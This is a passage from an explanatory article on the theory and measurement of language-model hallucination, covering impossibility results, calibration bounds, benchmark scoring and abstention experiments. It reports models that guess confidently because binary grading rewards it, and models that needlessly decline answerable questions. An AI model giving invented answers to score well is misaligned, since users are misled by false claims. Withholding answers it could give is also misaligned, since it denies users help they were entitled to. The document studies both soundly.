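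Results from the 1930s already show that a system that cannot abstain will sometimes be wrong. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Unlike the truth in the diagonal proof, this is a question a programmer might naturally ask. Any system that always answers it with Yes or No must be wrong about some programs.

For systems that can abstain, Imamura uses two sets, *A* and *B*, that have no members in common. The right answer is Yes for everything in *A* and No for everything in *B*. If a sound system covered both sets, the collection of every *x* for which it answers Yes would contain all of *A* and nothing from *B*. Because the system is a program, a program could also decide what belongs to this collection, and so separate the two sets. But logicians have long known of pairs of sets that no program can separate in this way, even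 though a program can list the members of each. No sound system can cover both sets in such a pair.

A standard example makes the difficulty easier to see. Some programs print "red" when they receive their own text as input, and others print "blue". Suppose that a system answers the question "Does this program print 'red' when it receives its own text?" and that it covers both groups without error. Someone could then write a program *P* that puts this question to the system about any text it receives. *P* prints "blue" if the system answers Yes, and "red" if the system answers No or abstains. When *P* receives its own text, there are three possibilities:

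- The system answers Yes. *P* then prints "blue", so the answer was wrong.
- The system answers No. *P* then prints "red", so the answer was wrong.
- The system abstains. *P* then prints "red", so the system has failed to cover a question with a definite answer.

A sound system must therefore abstain on *P*, although anyone could find the answer by running *P*. Developers could add this answer to the system, but the improved system would be a different program, and someone could write a new *P* for it.

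The system cannot run every program to see what it prints, because some programs never stop and the system must eventually reply. Imamura notes that a system allowed not to reply could answer correctly on both sets and run forever on other inputs. But for more complicated pairs of sets, even such a system cannot always answer correctly.

The limit also applies to mathematics. For the usual theories of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no sound system can answer Yes to every provable statement and No to every refutable one.

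Some areas are exempt because they are *decidable*, which means that a program can in principle answer every question in them correctly, without ever abstaining. One is Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. It can express, for example, that every whole number is either even or odd. The existence of such programs supports the claim that errors can be eliminated within a bounded domain, although Imamura cautions that a language model will not necessarily behave like one.

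Imamura does not claim a new theorem in computability theory or estimate how much coverage a system must lose. Few users ask about programs that read their own text, so the losses that matter to them come from questions a model is merely unsure about. Only tests of models can measure those losses.

### Tasks that are provably hard

A decidable question can still take too long to answer, so Xu and colleagues also list tasks on which models with limited computing time must fail. Some of these limits are proven, and others depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

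| Task | Why it is hard | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| List every string of *n* letters made from "a" and "b" | The list has 2ⁿ entries | None |
| Decide statements of Presburger arithmetic | The time needed grows doubly exponentially | None |
| Decide what follows from what in first-order logic | No program can do it in all cases | None |
| Find out whether some of a set of numbers add up to a target | NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP) | P ≠ NP |
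| Find out whether a logical formula can be made true (satisfiability) | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Decide what follows from what in propositional logic | As hard as satisfiability | P ≠ NP |

Such models cannot do the first three tasks, whether or not P = NP. Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time method for the other three, so those tasks do not establish a permanent limit on AI.

Hardness of this kind also concerns the worst cases, and it does not force a system to give a false answer. If the system finds values that make a formula true, it can check them quickly and safely answer Yes. If it finds none in the time available, it can abstain.

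Xu and colleagues tested the listing task on five models between December 2023 and May 2024. The prompt told the models to answer directly and not with a script. The best two, both versions of GPT-4, could list all strings of up to six letters made from "a" and "b", but failed at seven. These failures are poor evidence for the theorem, because the complete list for seven letters has only 128 entries and a program of a few lines can print it at once. Exponential growth is not yet an obstacle at that length, so the failures must have had a more ordinary cause.

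### Other impossibility arguments

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, draw on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list leaves some true statements without a proof. They consider a model that outputs "There are true facts beyond those in my training data." They count this as a hallucination if it is false, and also if it is true, because nothing in the training data could then verify it. But a true statement is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and this one is obviously true. The argument shows that training data are always incomplete, which does not force a model to say anything false.

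Banerjee and colleagues also argue from Turing's result that a model cannot predict its own output, and so might output anything, including falsehoods. However, a calculator can get the right result without predicting it first. Developers can also guarantee that a model stops by limiting the length of its output. Undecidability means that no single program is right in every case, which does not imply their claim that every answer has a non-zero probability of being wrong.

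In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some of the relevant knowledge. When the parts compete over a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. Karpowicz states that this does not prove the output false, since a model can be overconfident and still be right. The measured excess of confidence in a transformer, the usual design for language models, also depends on how one divides the model into parts. The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy. The theorem concerns confidence, so it does not add a reason why factual errors must occur.

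In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues combine three arguments. Their version of the diagonal proof covers models that assign probabilities to outputs, and it counts every output as correct except the one the model gives the highest probability. This answers Bowen Xu's objection that questions have many right answers, but they still define correctness so that the model fails. Their second argument uses Turing's result about programs that never stop and counts a refusal to answer as a failure, although they later recommend that systems abstain from tasks beyond their abilities.

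They also prove that retrieval offers an "absolute escape" from these limits. The proof models retrieval as an oracle, a source that always returns the truth, and assumes the system copies what it returns, but real documents can contain errors. In their experiment with a small model and invented scientific facts, accuracy with retrieval fell from about 98.6% to 76.5% after they corrupted 15% of the stored information.

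Wang and colleagues' remaining argument is that a model has finite memory, so it cannot store an unlimited amount of information that follows no pattern. Their example is a user who asks for the third paragraph on page 78 of George Orwell's *1984*, word for word. This is a separate and more practical reason for errors, because the statistical lower bound on errors in base models also concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. But it does not make a falsehood inevitable either, since a model that has not stored the paragraph can decline to recite it.

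## Does learning from text make errors inevitable?

Pretraining fits a model to text, and a good prediction of text can be false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this fact to prove a lower bound on how often a base model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to models that answer questions and can abstain. Unlike the diagonal proof, the bound gives a minimum error rate for ordinary facts such as birthdays. But it applies only to models whose output resembles their training text in a particular statistical sense, and post-training can change that resemblance.

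Kalai and Vempala illustrate the conflict with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text should offer "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the same program writes whole sentences like this on its own, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened.

### What a sample has missed

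Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%, by an estimate that came from Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. To see why, pick any of the 1,000 sightings and imagine that it came last. It would have been a new species at that point only if no other sighting was of the same species, which is true of 50 of the 1,000. The next bird is in almost the same position as that last one.

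This *Good-Turing estimate* works however common or rare the species are, and it is precise for large samples. With 100 million observations, the estimate is within about 0.0006 of the true probability in at least 99% of cases, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

The same reasoning applies to facts in training text. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, about 20% of the examples in a new batch of similar text will give a birthday that is not in the training data.

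The singleton rate divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, not by the number of people. Suppose ten training examples give birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different private citizen's. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, although half of the four people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem gives more weight to people whom the text mentions often, so neither percentage is a share of people.

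Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. New obituaries and town meeting minutes, for example, keep adding facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

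### From judging statements to generating them

A model could omit a fact that is missing from its training data, so the gap alone does not produce a falsehood. To show that a base model will tend to fill the gap, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of deciding whether a plausible statement is valid or an error, which they call *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are errors chosen at random, all equally likely.

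Any base model can perform this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then states:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training text that consists of statements the model would accept and the share of the model's own output that does.

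The factor of 2 follows from looking separately at the two possible mistakes in classification.

- *The model accepts an error.* Errors fill half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model generates any statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- *The model rejects a valid statement.* Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model also spends about 30% of its own output on statements it would reject. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, which is again twice the 15%.

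The classifier does no better than chance on birthdays missing from the training data. A missing date had no influence on the trained model, so we can treat it as if it were chosen at random after training. The misclassification rate on such questions is therefore one half on average, and doubling it gives an error rate close to 100% whenever the model names a date. The singleton rate is about how often these questions come up, so it is a lower bound on errors.

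### The birthday example

With the corrections for chance written out, the 2025 bound for facts that follow no pattern is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question (the right date and "I don't know"). The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The table below assumes a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples.

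| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | Assumed | 0.2000 |
| Correction for valid responses | 2 / 364 | −0.0055 |
| Correction for sampling | (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000 | −0.0146 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | | 0.18 − δ |

So if δ is zero, the model gives a false date in at least 18% of its responses to birthday questions, provided that people ask about the same birthdays that the text mentions, and equally often. The 20% is a hypothetical figure. With a dataset of one million examples, the bound falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it drops below zero and is useless.

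The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 renumbers the theorem but keeps the same inequality and constants. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version was much weaker for birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, instead of 2/|E|. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which is enough to eliminate the bound. Their version is useful only where falsehoods outnumber facts by a huge factor, as with sentences about who ate what, where and when.

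The 2025 bound can't be raised by much, because a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate close to it. Kalai and colleagues describe such a model, which memorises every date in its training data. For people whose dates are not in that data, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the underlying text, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

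This imaginary model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model produces the phrase as often as people write it, which depends on what the writers did not know and has little to do with which birthdays the model lacks.

Capital cities appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is about zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely make any. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles of books and articles should also appear several times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in indexes. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even one built from the same training data. If so, invented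 references are an engineering fault, and looking titles up in such a database should remove many of them.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise *cross-entropy*, a penalty that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the training text. Suppose the statements that the model would accept make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. Developers could then lower the penalty by multiplying the probabilities of all these statements by a number slightly above 1 and shrinking the rest to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that this adjustment changes the penalty at a rate of exactly δ. Unless δ is zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would still lower the penalty, and training should make it if the model is flexible enough.

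This is a good reason to expect a small δ, but the measurements from real models are only indirect evidence. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that it was less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that this differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns the statements a model generates freely.

The inequality also sets a minimum δ for a given error rate. In the birthday example, a model that makes no errors must have a δ of at least 0.18. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and strictly only for calibrated ones. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their result, despite their paper's title, does not prove that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training does not optimize for cross-entropy alone, so it can produce a model that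 departs from the statistics of its training text and makes fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues even say that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated. They measure miscalibration with δ, which compares the model's output with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A model that outputs "I don't know" for every birthday it has not memorised has a large δ, because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the text. Its confidence in the dates it does give can still match its accuracy.

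The theorem therefore allows for a model that can abstain and never makes false statements. But it implies that pretraining alone cannot produce such a model if the text contains many singletons and the model fits the text well.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. "Monofact" is another word for a singleton. They used simple models that predict each word from the words just before it, and four small neural models, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. They further trained the neural models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer. By changing how often each biography appeared, they varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%.

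Higher singleton rates led to more hallucination, as the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. For the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. The share of false statements in the model's free output fell by roughly 40%.

That figure overstates the benefit to someone who asks the model a question. Miao and Kearns also prompted the model for specific facts, such as a person's birthday, and its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, when it would otherwise have kept improving slowly. They think the method reduces false statements mainly because the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts, which it has learned well, and generates them more often. They warn that a model might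 become fixated on those facts.

The results also depended on the design of the model. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition early in training reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. These results are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a lower bound, so a miscalibrated model can still hallucinate more. But they show that only some kinds of miscalibration help, and Miao and Kearns have shown a useful kind only in small models with very regular data.

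### Learning from true statements alone

Besides calibration, another difficulty is that pretraining text lacks labelled falsehoods. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) examines whether a learner that sees only true statements can avoid hallucinating if it doesn't have to be calibrated.

The argument starts with a learner that must choose between two given models. Statements are numbers between 0 and 1. Model Low outputs random numbers below 0.5, and Model High outputs random numbers above 0.5. In one possible world, every number below 0.5 is true, along with a large but scattered set of numbers above it. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each side, so the learner can't tell which world its sample came from unless a number repeats. In at least one of the worlds, it will choose the wrong model more than a third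 of the time. Almost everything the wrong model outputs is false, although the other model would have made no errors.

The example is artificial, but it isolates a real problem. A sample of true statements does not show what proportion of similar statements are false.

A learner that may output anything can avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but then it adds nothing to them. To do better, it needs prior knowledge about which sets of statements could be the true ones. Wu and colleagues assume that the set of true statements belongs to a known family of sets. They measure the family's flexibility by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of statements that the family can divide into true and false in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the learner can push its hallucination rate below any target and still produce output as informative as the source of its examples.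 The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension and roughly doubles when the target is halved.

In this method, the learner keeps every candidate for the truth that fits the training examples, then chooses the most informative output that would be nearly free of errors whichever candidate is true. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this would take too much computation in practice. They also show that prior knowledge may not be enough for a learner that must choose from a fixed set of models, because the training examples may be too uninformative.

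Prior knowledge of this kind helps where the truth follows rules, as in spelling or arithmetic, but it barely helps with birthdays. Any combination of birthdays is possible, so the VC dimension grows with the number of people, and the learner needs to see nearly all the birthdays before it can state them reliably.

### Validity against breadth

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a model of learning without probabilities. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements in some possible world. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, an algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether its output was right. The algorithm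 succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs belongs to the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that an algorithm in the same position usually cannot work out which language the adversary picked. Producing valid statements is therefore easier than identifying the full set of them.

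A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this is possible and what the output can miss. Suppose the language is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm cannot determine whether −1 belongs to the language, but it can always output a number higher than any it has seen, which is valid in every case. But if the language is all whole numbers, the algorithm never outputs a negative one.

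A better algorithm cannot fix this completely. Suppose one eventually covered the whole language and nothing else, whichever language it was. While the adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, the algorithm must eventually settle on the numbers from 0 upwards, because they may be the entire language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm settles on the numbers from −1 upwards, then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary therefore lists every integer, and the algorithm wrongly excludes valid numbers infinitely many times.

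Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call full coverage *generation with breadth*. They prove that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm cannot achieve it when the language cannot be identified. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), concludes that validity and breadth inherently conflict under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier work.

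But those definitions are demanding, and errors can be avoided under a weaker one. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) require only that the algorithm cover a positive fraction of the language, and they find that it can do this and still eventually stop making errors. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they find that the largest fraction a single algorithm can guarantee is one half, measured along a ranking of the strings. Even an algorithm that knew the language could not guarantee more, because the adversary reveals one string for each string the algorithm outputs and can reveal about half of them before the algorithm outputs them.

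A model can generate a wide range of valid text overall while neglecting certain topics or styles, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure breadth region by region. For some collections of languages, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors risks leaving ever larger regions almost empty. When strings have several dimensions, as the numerical representations inside language models do, the best algorithm for one possible language can be worse for another, so the designer has to decide which possible languages matter most.

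A question-answering system that lost breadth would answer fewer questions. These theorems do not show how large the loss is for a real chatbot, because they assume that an adversary may reveal examples in the least helpful order and that the algorithm may make any finite number of errors before it settles. They add to the birthday bound by showing that some loss can remain even with unlimited data and computing power, if the data contain only true statements.

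### Detecting errors automatically

If a model cannot learn the boundary between true and false from true statements alone, a separate checking program faces the same difficulty. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees true statements one by one and can check whether a model can output a given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can output anything false. They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could also identify the full set of true statements from the examples, which is rarely possible.

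In the whole-number example, suppose a model can output every whole number, and the detector has been shown only the numbers from −3 to 100. The detector cannot determine whether −4 is false or the adversary just hasn't revealed it yet.

The general proof turns any working detector into a method for identifying the language. The method first discards every candidate language that lacks a string already revealed. A remaining candidate may still be too large, containing all the true statements and some false ones. The method therefore gives each candidate to the detector as if it were a language model's output, and the detector eventually flags those that contain falsehoods. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the correct language.

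Labelled errors remove this obstacle. If every possible statement eventually appears with a label marking it as true or false, the detector can check each one until it finds a statement labelled false that the model can output. This method works for every list of languages. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers as well as good ones.

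The guarantee is weak in practice. The detector recognises a falsehood only after someone has labelled that exact statement, and it can never confirm that a model is free of errors. It also classifies the model as a whole, so a model would fail for one false output in a billion, and users would not learn which answer to distrust. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs.

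Errors are much easier to avoid when the user supplies the source. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its prompt, because a program that can check the output against the document can discard the mistakes. Many intrinsic hallucinations therefore fall outside all of these impossibility results.

Labelling one wrong guess barely helps a model find a birthday that nobody recorded, because ruling out 3 March still leaves 364 dates. But a model can learn from labels on thousands of such guesses that its answers to this kind of question are nearly always wrong, which is enough for it to abstain.

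## Declining to answer: what it prevents and what it costs

Post-training can teach a model to abstain on questions that it usually gets wrong. Chatbots still guess often, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because their scoring favors guessing. Different scoring can make abstention the better choice. A model that withholds doubtful answers will answer fewer questions, including some it would have got right.

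### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most tests of language models use binary grading, in which a right answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that picks random dates for the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, which is still a higher score than a model gets by answering "I don't know" to all 1,000.

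Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a search sometimes finds nothing and tests still don't penalize a wrong guess. The incentive affects a model even if it has no information about the scoring. Developers use test scores to choose training data, training methods and the version they release, which tends to favor versions that guess.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from well-known leaderboards. Nine used binary grading, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions written by experts). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem should get 3 or 4 points, and a fair response that may contain hallucinations should get 5 or 6. An honest "I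 don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer even on WildBench.

Binary grading is reasonable where wrong answers are easy to catch, as with a software repair that fails its tests. It is a poor fit for questions whose answers the user cannot check. Separate tests for hallucination exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that they can offset the incentive to guess on other tests, because a developer who reduces guessing scores higher on a few specialised tests but lower on the famous ones.

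### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as India's JEE engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To reward answering only above a confidence threshold *t*, the examiner sets *L* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

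A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5/0.5 = 1, as on the AA-Omniscience test. A threshold of 0.75 gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, and 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1 = 9. The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The version in *Nature* has the correct figure. Examiners can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

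How much a threshold reduces coverage depends on how often the model has low confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model receives 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 10% on the last 100.

| Threshold | Penalty | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 766 | 234 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 900 | 756 | 144 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 700 | 636 | 64 |
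| 0.9 | 9 | 400 | 396 | 4 |

The first step in declining to answer prevents 90 false answers and loses only 10 right ones, while the last step prevents 60 false answers and loses 240 right ones. Computability theory shows that a system without errors must leave some questions unanswered, but on ordinary questions, right answers are lost because the system is unsure of them.

If a model is calibrated, the threshold also limits the share of its answers that are wrong to 1 − *t*. An operator would need a threshold of 0.999999 and a penalty of 999,999 to guarantee no more than one error per million answers this way.

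### Stating the penalty in the question

Evaluators of language models have usually applied such penalties when scoring the answers without mentioning them in the prompt. More cautious models then do better as the penalty rises, and developers have no agreed way to decide how cautious a model should be. Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* evaluation, in which every question comes with its scoring rule. For example, the prompt might include the rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. A single model can then score best at every threshold if it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above that threshold. They want to add such rules to established tests instead of creating new ones.

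Two OpenAI models show the difference this makes on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Question only** | | |
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Told to make its best guess** | | |
| Right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models are prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

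In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea outside testing. They state the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt and ask the model for its confidence, so they don't need access to its internal workings.

### The experiment on four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

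They applied it to SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) In the table below, each cell gives the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right, question only | Wrong, question only | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
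|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy, the usual headline figure, would reject it. When the prompt also included the scoring rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, and the same developer would adopt it.

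The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so the model uses the check to pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains at higher penalties are a fairer test of the check.

When the prompt contained only the question, Claude declined to answer about a third of the time. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so its caution had also led it to withhold some correct answers.

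Kalai and colleagues also used penalties of 3 and 9. Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, which is worse than always abstaining. Stating the penalty for an error is therefore not sufficient if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

The experiment shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but not whether developers will change their leaderboards or whether models trained under the new rules would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also consider it impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user.

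### What happens inside a model

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude declines to answer by default. Its researchers looked for *features* in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model responds as an assistant, but features that represent familiar people and topics switch this group off.

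The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same name in plain text, without the format of a conversation, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball". Post-training therefore teaches the model to decline when it responds as an assistant, but does not remove its earlier tendency to complete the sentence.

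The researchers then changed the features directly. Switching on the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for the basketball player Michael Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be very strong. The features they found are therefore only part of the mechanism.

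This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined. If this is typical, the model is more likely to make false statements about somewhat well-known people than about strangers, because it is more likely to decline questions about strangers.

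Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

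Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its response. They took the highest score for any token that doesn't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score for one that does. They predicted that the model would answer if the difference was positive and abstain otherwise, which was correct in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the larger difference about 81% of the time. The scores therefore contain information about whether a question is answerable, but the models often answer unanswerable ones anyway.

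Whether a model answers or abstains depends on a small share of its components, typically about 5%. Components that promote answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by amplifying each group up to threefold.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
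|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplification therefore reduces one error but increases the other, much as changing the threshold does. Multiplying the components that favour answering by ten nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but even multiplying the other group by a thousand did not eliminate false answers.

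Removing the components that favour abstaining made the models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the components that favour answering. The second removal also made the models much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The components that favour answering evidently help the models recognise when an answer exists, so developers cannot eliminate hallucination simply by deleting them.

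Reading the components without changing them worked better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the components' activity to decide when the model should abstain. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models on their own, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply, false answers fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the benefit came from fewer needless abstentions. The work also covers only questions without an answer, which excludes the wrong dissertation title and every other case in which a right answer exists.

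### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a program typically samples several responses to a question, scores them, and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. If a group consists of one abstention and one false answer, the abstention scores higher, and training reinforces it. Under a binary reward, the two responses get the same score, so the model cannot learn to prefer abstaining.

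The following results are averages over four tests for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
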